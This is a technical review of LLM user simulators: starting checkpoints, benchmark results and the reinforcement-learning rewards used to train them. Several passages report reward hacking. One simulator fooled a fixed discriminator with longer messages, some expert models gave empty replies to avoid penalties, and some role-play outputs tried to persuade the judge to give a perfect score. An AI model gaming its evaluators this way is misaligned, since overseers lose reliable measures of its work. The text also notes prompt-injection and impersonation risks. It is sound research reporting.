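UserLM-8b is also bad at following types of instruction that it didn't see in training. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted user turns into six categories, such as starting a new request, amending one, supplying information or correcting the assistant. They told each simulator which category of turn to write next, and a separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether it had done so. They trained their own simulator, UserIDA, on about 445,000 real user turns labeled with these categories.

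| Simulator | Right kind of turn, no instruction | Right kind of turn, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base, prompted | 40.3% | 56.2% |
| UserLM-8b | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| USP-8b | 56.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 51.2% | 77.3% |
| UserIDA, fine-tuned only | not reported | 82.0% |
| UserIDA, with reinforcement learning | not reported | 86.6% |

Two of the six kinds make up 81.4 percent of the labeled turns, so a simulator that always wrote the more common one would score at least about 41 percent. UserLM-8b barely beats that even when told what to do. The instruction raises its score by 8 points, compared with 16 for the untrained base model. Training it to write like a user may have weakened its ability to pick up a task from a prompt. The prompt format was also unfamiliar: it included a user profile and six worked examples, whereas UserLM-8b is designed for a single intent.

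UserIDA also started from Llama-3-8B base, so a base start doesn't prevent this kind of control as long as the simulator is trained on the instructions it will receive. UserIDA's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the same Qwen model labeled its training data, rewarded it during reinforcement learning and scored the test. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a version from an instruct checkpoint, which might have reached the same accuracy with fewer labeled turns.

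UserLM-8b imitates a broad population of chatbot users and has no separate input for a profile of a particular person. Naous and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it further for specific groups, such as non-native English speakers in Middle Eastern countries. USP-8b and UserIDA both use profiles, so developers can also teach a base model to use them if they have the data. Starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint might give a simulator some ability to follow a profile or an unusual instruction without new training. Prompted GPT-4o clearly has that ability, but nobody has measured how much of it remains after fine-tuning on user turns.

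### The model card's warnings and the safety cost

Microsoft released UserLM-8b for research and advises against commercial or real-world use without further testing. According to its model card, the simulator sometimes abandons its role or its intent, and it can invent facts or constraints that contradict the task. Microsoft designed and tested it in English only. It can also reproduce biases and errors from its base model and training conversations.

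The card recommends making the intent as specific as possible so that UserLM-8b invents less. But a developer who follows this advice will probably need two of the four filters, which are meant to stop the model from reciting a detailed problem or revealing all of it at once.

The card also says that nobody has systematically protected systems using UserLM against prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads take over its behavior. A simulated user reads everything the assistant writes, including text quoted from web pages, so an injection could corrupt a test without anyone noticing.

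The clearest drawback of starting from a base model is the lack of safety training. Naous and colleagues warn that the base model behind UserLM-8b has probably not had the usual training for safe output, so the simulator may produce toxic language more readily than an instruction-tuned model would. They didn't measure how often this happens. They also point out that current detectors don't easily recognize the simulator's messages as AI-written. A realistic simulator should be hard to detect, but this also makes it more useful for impersonating people online.

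Some of this may be an advantage for testing assistants. Real users can be rude or ask for harmful things, and a simulator that always refuses to play such a user can't test how the assistant responds. The risk is greater when developers use simulated conversations as training data, because the next model can learn from toxic messages unless someone filters them out. Starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint might not avoid the problem either, since fine-tuning on a million user turns could weaken the safety training along with the assistant's style. Naous and colleagues didn't compare toxicity between the two starting checkpoints, although they had both sets of simulators.

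## Released simulators compared on the same tasks, and the effect of reinforcement learning

The 65-task experiment covered only one trained simulator. Gul and colleagues compared six trained simulators and six prompted models on the same 2,000 tasks. Two of the trained simulators were their own: UserLM-2.0, the successor to UserLM-8B, and UserLM-2.0-SFT, the same simulator after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. Both started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Even the SFT version beat UserLM-8B, which started from a base model, on both naturalness and coverage.

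The benchmark can't show which starting checkpoint is better, because the training data changed along with the checkpoint. Its result appears to contradict the UserLM ablation, in which starting from the base checkpoint produced much more natural writing.

### How the benchmark scores a conversation

The tasks come from real WildChat conversations with at least two user turns. For each one, an assistant model wrote a vague intent, and another listed one to seven subgoals, the separate things the user wanted. The simulator received the intent but not the subgoals, so it had to work out what a user with that goal would ask for. In the 65-task experiment, by contrast, the simulator was given the full problem. Each simulator held four conversations per task, of up to six user turns each, with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant.

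| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Quality | Conversations free of three errors: reciting the intent, repeating an earlier message, and switching from user to assistant in the middle of a turn |
| Coverage | The average share of the subgoals that the user's messages express |
| Ended | Conversations in which the simulator produces the end token |
| Naturalness pass | Conversations that at least one of three detectors scores at 0.5 or more for being human |
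| Valid | Conversations with no quality error, an ending, at least 80 percent coverage and a naturalness pass |

The three detectors are Pangram and two small classifiers that Gul and colleagues trained to tell real WildChat users from simulated ones. One classifier is specific to the simulator being tested, and the other was trained on all the simulators together. Fooling only one of the three detectors is easy, and the pass rate hides some differences between them.

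All figures in this table are percentages:

| Simulator | Start | Quality | Coverage | Ended | Naturalness pass | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | Instruct | 99.3 | 79.7 | 49.8 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | Instruct | 59.2 | 76.9 | 48.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| USP | Base | 46.1 | 63.2 | 42.1 | 43.7 | 5.0 |
| UserLM-8B | Base | 47.6 | 64.2 | 37.5 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
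| SFTUser-14B | Instruct | 55.5 | 60.7 | 66.4 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | Instruct | 75.9 | 76.0 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | Instruct | 89.8 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| People | | 87.9 | 96.0 | 100 (by definition) | 100 | 80.2 |

GPT-5.6-Sol has the highest naturalness pass rate of the six prompted models, at only 10.2 percent. Newer assistants still have the style problem that the earlier tests found in GPT-4o.

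Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that UserLM-2.0 started from, passed on naturalness in 2.6 percent of conversations when prompted to act as a user. After supervised fine-tuning on real users' turns, it passed in 68.2 percent.

UserLM-8B and SFTUser-14B, which were trained on the same WildChat collection, are effectively tied on validity. The 1.1-point gap is about one standard error if we count each task once. UserLM-8B does better with all three detectors, while SFTUser-14B makes fewer quality errors and ends many more of its conversations. The style result supports the ablation only weakly, because the two models also differ in size and family.

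USP's low validity is not good evidence against base starts, because Gul and colleagues gave it the intent in place of the user profile it was designed to take. In the six UserLM tests, USP matched the instruct starts on intent adherence and kept to its role in 98.05 percent of cases, more often than any simulator in the checkpoint ablation. A base start therefore doesn't necessarily weaken role adherence either.

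Tasks with more subgoals are much harder for every simulator, though not for people:

| Valid conversations, % | 1 subgoal | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP | 14 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| UserLM-8B | 50 | 28 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 56 | 33 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 85 | 58 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 91 | 74 | 50 | 32 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
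| People | 88 | 90 | 76 | 68 | 82 | 79 | 82 |

For tasks with four or more subgoals, a developer would have to discard at least 95 percent of UserLM-8B's conversations. Even with UserLM-2.0, about two-thirds of the conversations with four or five subgoals are unusable. Its coverage declines less than its validity as the number of subgoals grows. With seven subgoals, it still conveys 79 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for the SFT version.

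Some differences in behavior don't follow the starting checkpoint. UserLM-8B used a median of 204 words for each subgoal it conveyed, compared with 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol, 54 for UserLM-2.0-SFT and 34 for people. About 31 percent of UserLM-8B's turns conveyed no subgoal, and SFTUser-14B's figure is nearly the same. So a simulator trained from a base checkpoint can also be wordy, especially when it recites or repeats itself.

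### Why the successor beat UserLM-8B

The two simulators have the same number of parameters and nearly the same training settings, but several other things changed:

| | UserLM-8B | UserLM-2.0-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Llama3-8b base | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Source of conversations | WildChat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
| Conversations used for training | 343,951 | 167,625 |
| Conversations with one user turn | Kept | Removed |
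| First messages containing labels such as "Assistant:" | No special filter | Removed |
| Writer of the training intents | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Writer of the test intents | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |

UserLM-2.0-SFT had less training data, but all of it resembled the test data, because both sets of conversations went through the same filters and the same model wrote their intents. The two classifiers also learned to recognize real users from this filtered data, which gives UserLM-2.0-SFT a further advantage.

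Pangram gives a fairer comparison because it wasn't trained on WildChat. UserLM-2.0-SFT leads UserLM-8B by 26.8 points on the general classifier (50.7 against 23.9), but by only 10.5 points on Pangram (50.7 against 40.2). Much of the apparent lead in naturalness may therefore come from a better fit to WildChat.

Compared with those from the ablation, these Pangram scores suggest that the instruct start didn't get better. The 8b instruct-start simulator scored 56.54 for naturalness in the ablation, and a similar simulator scores 50.7 here. UserLM-8B's score fell from 80.21 to 40.2. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier test used only opening messages and an earlier version of the detector. But real people's score fell only from 90.15 to 85.1, so these differences can't easily explain why UserLM-8B's score halved.

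One possible reason is that UserLM-8B recites its intent, which an AI wrote. More than half of its conversations contain at least one of the three quality errors. Gul and colleagues don't mention using the four output filters that Naous and colleagues added for UserLM-8B, one of which rejects exact copies. UserLM-8B's Pangram score also falls from 68 on tasks with one subgoal to 23 on tasks with seven, so it may still open a simple conversation convincingly but be unconvincing in a complicated one.

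The filter on first messages may help explain another of the three errors, switching from user to assistant in mid-turn. Gul and colleagues found that many WildChat users had pasted whole chat histories or example dialogues into their first message. A simulator trained on such messages learns that a user turn can contain an assistant's lines. Role switching could therefore come from the data, in which case starting from a base checkpoint wouldn't prevent it. The benchmark pools the three errors, so we can't tell whether role switching is more common in simulators trained from base or instruction-tuned checkpoints.

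Gul and colleagues give no reason for choosing an instruct checkpoint, and they report no run from a base checkpoint in their main results or training appendix. One more supervised run, fine-tuning the base version of Llama3.1-8B on the same 167,625 conversations, would directly test which starting checkpoint works better.

### How the reinforcement learning works

Supervised training teaches the simulator to predict one turn at a time, after a real conversation. Reinforcement learning lets it hold whole conversations and rewards it for how they turn out. UserLM-2.0's training has five steps:

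1. The simulator receives an intent and holds eight separate conversations about it with Qwen3.5-9B.
2. A program checks each conversation for copying and repetition, and Qwen3.5-9B, now acting as a judge, checks for the remaining quality errors. It also counts how many subgoals the user conveyed.
3. A discriminator, a small classifier with 395 million parameters, reads the intent and the user's messages and estimates the probability that a real person wrote them.
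4. The scores combine into one reward for each conversation, and the training makes the better conversations of the eight more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. After every 25 rounds of this, the discriminator trains again on the simulator's latest conversations.

The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,\big(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{ending}}\big)$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator makes any of the three errors and 1 otherwise, and a quality of 0 makes the whole reward 0. Coverage is the share of subgoals the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator's estimate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The ending term is 0.2 if the simulator ends after conveying every subgoal, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends.

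The reward can favor an incomplete conversation that passes as human over a complete one that doesn't. A conversation that conveys all five of its subgoals and ends properly, but doesn't pass as human to the discriminator, would earn 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. One that conveys four of the five and ends too early, but does pass, would earn 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6.

The method for step 4 is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In its standard form, it compares each reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the eight conversations about the same intent:

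$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes the tokens of a conversation more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it's negative. Comparing conversations about the same intent stops easy tasks from dominating. Full training runs for 156 rounds of 64 intents each, or about 80,000 conversations in total.

### Why a fixed discriminator fails

With enough training, a simulator can easily learn to fool a small classifier. In early experiments with a discriminator that was never retrained, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 rounds by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Real users don't do this, but the discriminator's training data had no examples of simulators that did, so it hadn't learned to penalize the behavior.

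Retraining the discriminator closes such loopholes. Half of each new training set comes from the latest 25 rounds and half from earlier ones, so the discriminator learns to detect the simulator's newest exploits without forgetting the old ones. Gul and colleagues tested every version of the discriminator on conversations from every stage of training. The simulator could usually fool older versions, but newer versions recognized its earlier conversations as simulated.

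They also trained variants with other rewards, all from the same instruct-start SFT model. "Own detector" is the average score from the classifier that specializes in the simulator under test, and higher means more human:

| Version | Coverage | Ended | Own detector | Pangram | Naturalness pass | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.0 | 62.5 | 25.3 | 50.7 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 9.4 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
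| Fixed discriminator | 88.7 | 73.4 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| LLM judge rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 91.6 | 80.7 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| LLM judge picks the real conversation | 92.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| No naturalness reward | 90.4 | 56.2 | 6.6 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| No ending reward | 90.4 | 32.6 | 1.8 | 68.7 | 71.0 | 18.1 |
| No coverage or ending reward | 89.8 | 30.3 | 2.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 19.0 |

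Coverage rises in every variant, even without a reward for it. The discriminator is given the intent, so it can learn that real users pursue all their goals and penalize a simulator that doesn't.

Training with a bad naturalness reward is worse than training without one. With a fixed discriminator as the reward, the pass rate fell from 68.2 to 11.3 percent, which is about the level of prompted GPT-5.6-Sol. With the LLM judges, the average message length grew to as much as 400 words.

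Whether UserLM-2.0's training keeps the SFT model's naturalness depends on the detector. Pangram's score rose from 50.7 to 59.2. The score from the simulator's own detector fell from 25.3 to 9.4, below UserLM-8B's 12.7, and the general classifier's fell from 50.7 to 36.1. The pass rate still rose slightly because one favorable detector is enough to pass. The simulator now sounds less like an assistant but is easier to recognize as UserLM-2.0, probably because its conversations have become more alike. Most of the gain in validity comes from better coverage, fewer quality errors and more reliable endings.

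The variant with no naturalness reward is the most relevant to the choice of checkpoint. Rewarding only the task lowered the Pangram score from 50.7 to 34.4, so the text became more assistant-like again. The instruction-tuned checkpoint may retain an assistant style that this training brings back, or any model might drift this way when a judge rewards it for complete requests. Training the same variant from a base checkpoint would distinguish between these explanations.

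LLM judges can work better with more safeguards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a different group from the one behind UserIDA, had a judge compare the simulator's next message with the one the real person wrote. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1 (certain that the real message is the human one) to 7 (certain that the simulated one is), and the reward is

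$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 removes any incentive for the simulator to seem more human than the real person, which happened in early experiments. A separate penalty discourages messages much longer or shorter than the real one. The judge also reads the person's earlier messages and is a far larger model than the 9-billion-parameter one that Gul and colleagues used. With its best prompt, that smaller model picked the real conversation only 71 percent of the time.

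Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real message. In chats, they picked the simulator's message 49 percent of the time after supervised training and 57 percent after reinforcement learning. On Reddit, the figures were 41 and 50 percent. The simulator started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and people could hardly tell it from a real chatbot user even before reinforcement learning. That agrees with PALATE, where simulators also wrote one message in the middle of a real person's conversation. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less reliable judges than a language model, and the test doesn't show how the simulator would do over a whole conversation.

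### What other developers start from

Most newer simulators trained with reinforcement learning start from instruction-tuned checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, switched off. Only the post-trained version has this mode, so they started from that version. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated customers from Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their simulator reasons before it speaks, so they probably used post-trained checkpoints too.

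UserLM-R1 shows why a developer might start from an instruction-tuned model for its reasoning rather than its writing style. Zhang and colleagues wanted simulated customers that bargain and resist manipulation, such as false urgency from a sales agent. They trained on generated conversations rather than logs of real users, and rewarded sound reasoning and consistency with a profile. On their measure of vulnerability to manipulation, where lower is better, prompted Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 without reasoning and 31.4 with it, while UserLM-R1-8B scored 14.1. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which a post-trained model can already do. However, training on generated conversations can't teach a model how real users write.

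HumanLM, another simulator trained with reinforcement learning, aims to match people's underlying goals, opinions and emotions. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that HumanLM was trained from an instruction-tuned checkpoint and warns that this may suppress the variety of human behavior. In the 2,000-task benchmark, a version of HumanLM made for writing opinions produced valid conversations 0.2 percent of the time. The test suited it poorly because most of the persona fields in its input format were marked as missing.

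| Simulator | Starting checkpoint | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8B | Llama3-8b base | No |
| USP-8b | Llama3-8b base | Not in the version tested here |
| UserIDA | Llama-3-8B base | Yes |
| OSim-8B | Qwen3-8B base | Indirectly |
| SFTUser-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No |
| UserLM-2.0 | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes |
| HumanLM | Instruction-tuned | Yes |
| Turing-reward simulator | Qwen3-8B, post-trained | Yes |
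| UserLM-R1 | Qwen3 8B and 32B, probably post-trained | Yes |

Zhou and colleagues, who built OSim-8B in the OdysSim project, explain their choice of starting checkpoint. They argue that pretraining already covers a broad range of human language and behavior, while assistant training makes a model verbose, agreeable and uniform. They wanted to specialize a base model without having to undo assistant training.

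### Both starts on the OdysSim data

OdysSim also contains a third comparison of base and instruction-tuned starts on the same data, mostly in a footnote and the appendices. It tests more than user simulation, because the data covers human behavior much more broadly. Zhou and colleagues combined 62 public datasets, including WildChat, Reddit threads, film dialogue and psychology experiments, into about 10 billion tokens. They first trained the models on this collection, a stage they call midtraining, then added what models had learned through reinforcement learning on 23 benchmark tasks.

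| 8B models | Base start | Instruct start |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before training | 12.54 | 14.13 |
| Perplexity after midtraining | 4.95 | 4.99 |
| Average on the 23 tasks before training | 26.9 | 48.3 |
| Average after midtraining | 41.1 | 43.1 |
| Average after all stages | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| Similarity to real τ-bench customers after all stages | 75.4 | 71.4 |

The perplexities after midtraining are almost identical. Starting from an instruct checkpoint therefore doesn't always produce a gap as large as the one in the UserLM ablation (27.25 against 7.42 at 8b). The Llama models, the smaller amount of data or the training settings must have contributed to that gap. With 4-billion-parameter models, the OdysSim gap is larger but still modest (5.28 for the base start and 5.94 for the instruct start).

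Equal perplexity doesn't prove equal style. Zhou and colleagues don't report a test like Pangram for both starting checkpoints, and many of their datasets consist of ratings or multiple-choice answers, where style hardly matters. But the 8B models' perplexities are also very close on the conversational datasets alone, at 7.62 and 7.73.

More training seems to make the starting checkpoint matter less, at least on the 23 tasks. The instruct model's lead over the base model shrank from 21.4 points to 2.0 after midtraining and to 1.1 after reinforcement learning. When Zhou and colleagues skipped midtraining, reinforcement learning alone cut the lead to 2.2 points.

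In that later stage, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate expert for each task by reinforcement learning, starting each one from an instruct model. They then fine-tuned OSim-8B on 58,702 of the experts' best responses. OSim-8B therefore started from a base model but learned its final skills from experts that started from instruct models. Two models that copy the same experts will naturally end up alike, so we can infer little from their similarity about what would happen if a simulator that started from a base model went through reinforcement learning itself.

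Some models also learned to exploit the rewards. When a judge subtracted points for mistakes, some experts learned to give replies such as "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to get wrong. In a role-playing task, 20 to 25 percent of conversations contained attempts to influence the judge, such as saying that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Using a detector to penalize these attempts brought that share close to zero.

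The τ-bench scores use the same index on which people score 92.7, and the training data didn't include customer service. The base start led by 4.0 points with the 8B models and 2.7 with the 4B models, and the 8B instruct start scored no higher than the untrained instruct model. The 8B base start's biggest advantage was in how it reacted to the agent, where it scored 93.2, compared with 83.6 for the instruct start and 93.5 for people. On conversational style, the two 8B models scored 46.4 and 45.1, and the 4B instruct start beat the 4B base start by 37.8 to 30.0. All four were far below people, who scored 87.4.

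## A trial with people: assistants trained against an instruction-tuned simulator

Detectors and benchmarks measure how closely a simulator resembles real users, but a developer who trains an assistant against a simulator cares more about whether people like the resulting assistant. In a study published in May 2026, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare them. Training against a prompted simulator brought no measurable benefit, but there was a benefit from training against SFTUser, a simulator fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

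The idea has a precedent in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where researchers found that a computer player coordinated well with people if it had practiced with an imitation of human players.

### How the experiment works

All four simulators come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

| Simulator | How it works | First message of each conversation |
|---|---|---|
| RPUser1 | A prompt tells the model to act as a user who makes little effort | Written by the model |
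| RPUser2 | Same prompt | A real user's, from WildChat |
| RPUser3 | Same prompt, but often with a different type of user, such as an impatient one or a careless typist | A real user's |
| SFTUser | Fine-tuned on 268,636 WildChat conversations | A real user's |

The assistant is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator receives an intent taken from a WildChat conversation. The assistant doesn't see it.
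2. The two models hold five separate conversations about that intent, each with at most five user turns.
3. Two judge models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, read each conversation along with the intent and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
4. GRPO, the method used for UserLM-2.0, makes the assistant's replies in the better conversations more likely. The simulator's weights stay fixed.

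Every training run uses the same judges, scoring instructions and untrained assistant, so differences between the trained assistants should come from the simulator or from chance in training. With RPUser3, all five conversations about an intent use the same type of user. Otherwise the assistant would lose reward just for being paired with a user who is hard to please.

SFTUser needed a filter despite its instruct start: when it repeated its previous message, the team regenerated the turn at a slightly higher temperature.

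### What people preferred

Each participant picked a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and answered a few questions about it so that they had a real goal in mind. They then wrote to two anonymous assistants at once and saw the replies side by side in random order. After each turn they chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns.

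The trial compared three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained against RPUser1 and the one trained against SFTUser. At least 90 people judged each pair. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $n$ choices, the win rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{n}$$

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RPUser1-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| SFTUser-trained against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
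| SFTUser-trained against RPUser1-trained | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training against SFTUser helped only modestly, since the untrained assistant still won about four in ten comparisons. Participants often described the SFTUser-trained assistant as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary. They liked the RPUser1-trained assistant's complete, well-structured drafts but often called it stiff and full of bullet points.

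The trial doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. RPUser1 wrote its own opening messages, while SFTUser started from real ones, so some of the 57.3 percent could come from the better openings. RPUser2 would have been a fairer baseline, but the team compared it with SFTUser only in automated tests.

### WildBench

The main automated test is WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real WildChat users that the developers kept out of training. The assistant reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Three judge models, none of them used in training, then vote on whether the reply meets each item on a checklist of about 11 requirements. The team also repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant:

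| Assistant trained against | Checklist items met, 3B | Win rate against untrained, 3B | Checklist items met, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | | 33.5% |
| RPUser1 | 53.6% | 55.4% | 36.1% |
| RPUser2 | 56.6% | 59.9% | 37.8% |
| RPUser3 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 39.1% |
| SFTUser | 61.5% | 68.4% | 42.9% |

Real opening messages are the only difference between RPUser1 and RPUser2, and they account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between RPUser1 and SFTUser at 3B. The other 4.9 points come from fine-tuning. When the two assistants compete directly, the one trained against SFTUser beats the one trained against RPUser2 60.0 percent of the time (±2.7 points). So fine-tuning the instruct model helps beyond the effect of real openings, at least on this benchmark.

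Suh and colleagues describe only one training run for each combination of simulator and assistant, and their intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. The ranking was the same at both assistant sizes, though, so it is less likely to be due to luck.

The gap between the SFTUser- and RPUser1-trained assistants is largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). There is no significant difference in math and coding. The participants had writing tasks, the kind where the simulator matters most, and a trial on programming tasks might have found no difference between the assistants.

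WildBench also favors SFTUser somewhat, since its tasks come from the same population of users that SFTUser imitates. That may partly explain why the win rate over the untrained assistant is 68.4 percent on WildBench but 58.1 percent with people.

Another result weakens the case for using any simulator. An assistant trained on single replies to real WildChat conversation histories, with no simulated user, met 61.0 percent of the checklist items and was even with the SFTUser-trained assistant in direct comparison (49.3 ± 2.8 percent). WildBench suits this method particularly well because it also tests single replies to fixed histories. In whole conversations with simulated users, the SFTUser-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, but people did not compare the two assistants.

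### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 instruct model on WildChat and trained a 3B assistant against each:

| Fine-tuned simulator | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Checklist items met by its assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.97 | 4.85 | 60.7% |
| 14B (SFTUser) | 7.43 | 4.22 | 61.5% |
| 32B | 7.27 | 4.01 | 64.8% |

The difference between the 7B and 14B results could be due to chance, but the assistant trained against the 32B simulator beat the one trained against SFTUser in 56.8 percent of comparisons (±2.8).

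A larger prompted simulator helps much less. Assistants trained against RPUser3 met 57.5 percent of the items when it ran on Qwen3-14B and 59.2 percent when it ran on Qwen3-32B, both newer models. The paper reports no significant gain from size, though its table shows a win rate of 53.3 percent for the 32B version over the 14B version, with an interval that just excludes 50. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned 7B simulator met slightly more items than either.

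Naous and colleagues found the opposite pattern in perplexity for their two simulators trained from instruction-tuned checkpoints, so simulators that start from such checkpoints don't generally get worse with size. The comparison isn't exact, because the UserLM figures come from PRISM rather than WildChat and the two Llama models belong to different releases.

### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

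An assistant can earn high rewards by learning the quirks of one simulator. To check for this, the team paired each trained assistant with every simulator, plus one that none of them had met. This was SFTUser2, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations that don't overlap with SFTUser's training data. The table gives the judges' scores, rescaled to 100:

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | RPUser1-trained | RPUser2-trained | RPUser3-trained | SFTUser-trained |
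|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPUser1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| RPUser2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| RPUser3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| SFTUser | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| SFTUser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The SFTUser-trained assistant is best in every row, even with the prompted simulators that the other assistants were trained on. The RPUser1-trained assistant gains 20.0 points over the untrained one with the simulator it was trained on and 11.9 with SFTUser2, but it gained almost nothing with people. A large improvement with simulated users can therefore disappear with real ones, and a developer who tests only with the training simulator wouldn't notice.

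The SFTUser-trained assistant's lead over the RPUser2-trained one grows in later turns when SFTUser plays the user, but stays about the same when RPUser2 does. In the trial with people, the SFTUser-trained assistant's win rate also tended to rise as the conversation went on.

These tests can't detect a weakness that all the simulators share, and all five come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If some of that model's assistant style survives fine-tuning, SFTUser2 probably has it too. Pairing the same assistants with UserLM-8b, which was trained from a base checkpoint, would be a more independent check. It would also take little effort, because the assistants and UserLM-8b are publicly available.

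### What the trial says about an instruct start

Fine-tuning removed enough of the instruct model's assistant habits to make it useful for training assistants, even though the simulator was still unreliable. In the benchmark by Gul and colleagues, only 14.1 percent of SFTUser's conversations were valid. An assistant may be able to learn from many flawed conversations if the simulated users behave differently enough from a prompted model.

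To check which traits had become more human, Suh and colleagues also had the simulators continue real WildBench conversations and compared their messages with what the users had written. SFTUser matched people more closely than the prompted simulators did on typing errors, punctuation, message length, sentiment and meaning, and was much better at stopping at the right time. On capitalization, word length and the mix of parts of speech, neither type was clearly better.

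Simulators that matched people's message lengths and endings tended to produce better assistants, but matching their capitalization or word length made no visible difference. A simulator that still writes somewhat tidily, like an assistant, might therefore train an assistant just as well. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only a handful of simulators, and the fine-tuned ones differ from the prompted ones in many ways.

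SFTUser also never had to write an opening message, where leftover assistant style appeared in the UserLM ablation. A developer who has a list of goals but no real first messages might get worse results from SFTUser.

Starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint also doesn't guarantee that the finished simulator can follow elaborate instructions. Suh and colleagues expect SFTUser to struggle with the long task descriptions in τ-bench because they trained it only on short intents, but they report no test of this.

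The paper gives no reason for choosing an instruct checkpoint. The choice suits the research question, because using the same model for the prompted and fine-tuned simulators keeps model size and family from affecting the comparison. It also means the results don't show whether starting from a base checkpoint would have been better.

One simulator in the appendix may have started from a base checkpoint. A table of perplexities lists it as Meta-Llama-3-8B, the name of Meta's base model, but the caption describes the starting checkpoints as instruction-tuned, so the label may be wrong. Fine-tuning on WildChat lowered its perplexity from 7.71 to 4.06, compared with 4.85 for the 7B Qwen simulator and 4.01 for the 32B one, though perplexities aren't directly comparable between Llama and Qwen. The team trained no assistant against the Llama simulator.

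### The missing comparison

A later study comes close to supplying a base-start version. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, fine-tuned simulators from base versions of Google's Gemma 3 and used the 4B ones to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their main interest was in simulators that privately rate each reply before writing the next message, but they also trained an ordinary base-start simulator. With an external judge supplying the rewards in every case, they got these WildBench results:

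| Assistant trained against | Checklist items met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 28.78% |
| Prompted Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 39.79% |
| Base-start simulator | 40.59% |
| Base-start simulator with private ratings | 41.08% |

In the Gemma study, the ordinary base-start simulator's advantage over the prompted one was only 0.80 points. For the same 1.5B assistant, SFTUser's advantage over RPUser2 was 5.1 points, and both of those simulators also started from real first messages. This gap doesn't show that instruct starts are better. The Gemma simulators were less than a third of SFTUser's size and wrote at most two messages per conversation, compared with SFTUser's four, and the two studies used different judges. The Gemma study also had no fine-tuned instruct start and no trial with people.

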